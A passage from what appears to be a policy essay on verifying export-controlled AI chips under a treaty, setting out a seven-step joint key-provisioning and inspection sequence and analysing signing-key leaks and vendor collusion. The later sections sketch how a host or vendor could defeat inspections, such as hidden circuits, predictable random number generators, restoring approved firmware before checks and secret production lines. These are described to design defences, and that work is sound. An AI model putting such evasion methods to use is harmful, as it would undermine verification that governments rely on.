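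NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers and compared them with the Clipper chip. The US government promoted that encryption chip in the 1990s and would have held copies of its keys.

NVIDIA's denial is plausible, since the discovery of a backdoor would badly damage its sales abroad. But China had no way to confirm the denial, because the company controls the firmware signing key. Even if a chip ships without a backdoor, a vendor with that key could add one in a later update, if the owner installed the update.

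The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, gave China a further reason for concern. As introduced, the bill would require location verification in export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with it. An arms-control inspector might want the same information. China would probably find a location check more acceptable if both states agreed on its design and received the results.

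### A sequence for accepting chips

The seven steps below combine Simmons's principle with methods from key ceremonies, SIM factories and the proposals for AI chips. They do not appear as a single procedure in any of these sources.

| Step | Evidence the inspecting party receives | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the design | Complete design files, and firmware source code that its own engineers have compiled | Every chip may have the same flaw, and the factory would copy it faithfully |
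| 2. Create the root keys jointly | Its own part of each key, and a calculation of the public key that it can repeat | One party may be able to sign alone; the parties must start again before any chip accepts the key |
| 3. Observe provisioning | A list of chips' public keys that its own staff recorded in the factory | Someone may have copied secrets, and tests of the finished chips wouldn't reveal it; the parties should reject the batch |
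| 4. Sample and reconcile | Laboratory images, and matching counts of wafers, chips, scrap and certificates | The batch may include altered or invented chips, or real ones may be missing |
| 5. Enrol each chip with both parties' random bits | A new public key from a chip that is physically in front of its inspectors | The chip stays off the list of trusted devices |
| 6. Rehearse revocation | Test chips that reject the old key and start with a spare | A real leak might be impossible to repair, so the parties shouldn't rely on the chips yet |
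| 7. Keep checking from outside | Power and network readings, unannounced visits and intelligence | A conflict with the chips' reports justifies an inspection but doesn't prove cheating |

To make the later steps possible, the chip should be designed to generate its own secret, hold spare key hashes, and require both parties' signatures on firmware. Neither party should be able to open the debug port alone. Each party can compile the agreed source code and calculate the expected hashes itself, so they don't need a key for reference measurements.

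Enrolment is the hardest step, because the host must not see the inspecting party's random bits. Encrypting the bits for delivery doesn't help, because a host with the factory secret might be able to decrypt them. Inspectors would have to write the bits with their own equipment, in a room they had searched, before the chip went to the host. One contribution from each party would fill Caliptra's fuses for owner-added entropy, so a design for treaty use should have space for several more rounds of contributions.

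The parties could rehearse a key replacement by taking 20 finished chips, revoking a key on each, and timing how long it takes to get them running with a spare. At $30,000 per chip, losing all of them would cost only $600,000. The rehearsal should include the paperwork and the key holders' travel, since these could delay a real replacement more than the work on the chips would.

Chips already in use have missed the first three steps. Inspectors can still count, test and externally monitor them, but should treat the chips' own reports as supporting evidence. A retrofitted security device could go through all seven steps, even though the AI chip next to it couldn't.

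### If one signing key leaks

Suppose 10,000 chips have passed these steps, and someone steals a firmware signing key three years later. The consequences depend on whose key it is.

If the host's key leaks, an outside thief can't do much with it, because the chips also require the inspecting party's signature. But if the inspecting party stole the key, it has both keys and could sign firmware that spies on the host or disables its chips. The host can refuse to install that firmware, as long as nobody else can write to its machines.

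A leak of the inspecting party's key is worse if the host gets a copy. The host already has its own key, so it could then sign any firmware and secure boot would no longer restrict it. Attestation should still expose altered firmware, because the inspecting party calculated the expected hash itself and the stolen key can't change it. But the host could restore the approved firmware before each occasional check, so inspectors would need frequent reports at unpredictable times, along with readings from outside the chip.

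Both parties would then switch to spare keys. If they could update 500 chips a day, the work would take 20 days. Inspectors should be present, because a host with both old keys might have used altered firmware to revoke the spares. The inspectors would notice this when a chip failed to start with the new firmware. In the worst case, the parties would have to remove that chip from service, but they would know which chip it was.

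Theft of an endorsing authority's key would cause less trouble than it does today. Inspectors would have a list of the 10,000 real chips' public keys from enrolment, so the parties could keep using those chips while they replaced the authority.

An unreported leak is more dangerous. A party might not know about it, or might be too embarrassed to admit it. The steps limit the damage from such a leak but offer no direct way to discover it. Each party should therefore replace its keys on a schedule, as IANA does, even when it doesn't suspect a theft.

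### If the vendor colludes

A vendor that works for the host is harder to defend against than a thief, because it takes part in several steps. Some of its attacks are easy to block. It can't enrol a chip that doesn't exist, since inspectors must have the chip in front of them. Even if it keeps a copy of a factory secret, it still lacks the inspecting party's random bits.

The vendor could get around both protections by altering the silicon. It could add a random number generator whose output it can predict, and a hidden circuit that sends the inspecting party's bits to the host. The host could then calculate the device key and forge reports without opening the chip. Only the design review and the laboratory images could reveal this, and the laboratory would have to recognize the circuit.

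Sampling can easily miss a few altered chips, so the vendor might alter only ten. That is 0.1% of the total, too few to make much difference to a limit on large training runs, but possibly enough to let someone copy a secret AI model. The sequence therefore suits limits on computing power much better than rules about keeping models secure.

The vendor could also make extra chips on a secret production line, and reconciliation would miss them. To find them, the inspecting party would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and records of chipmaking equipment purchases.

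If the vendor works for the inspecting party instead, the host can refuse to sign suspicious updates and keep attestation reports inside the building. A remote shutdown circuit in the silicon would be harder to find. The host would need its own laboratory to examine its own random sample of chips, just as the inspecting party would if the vendor worked for the host.
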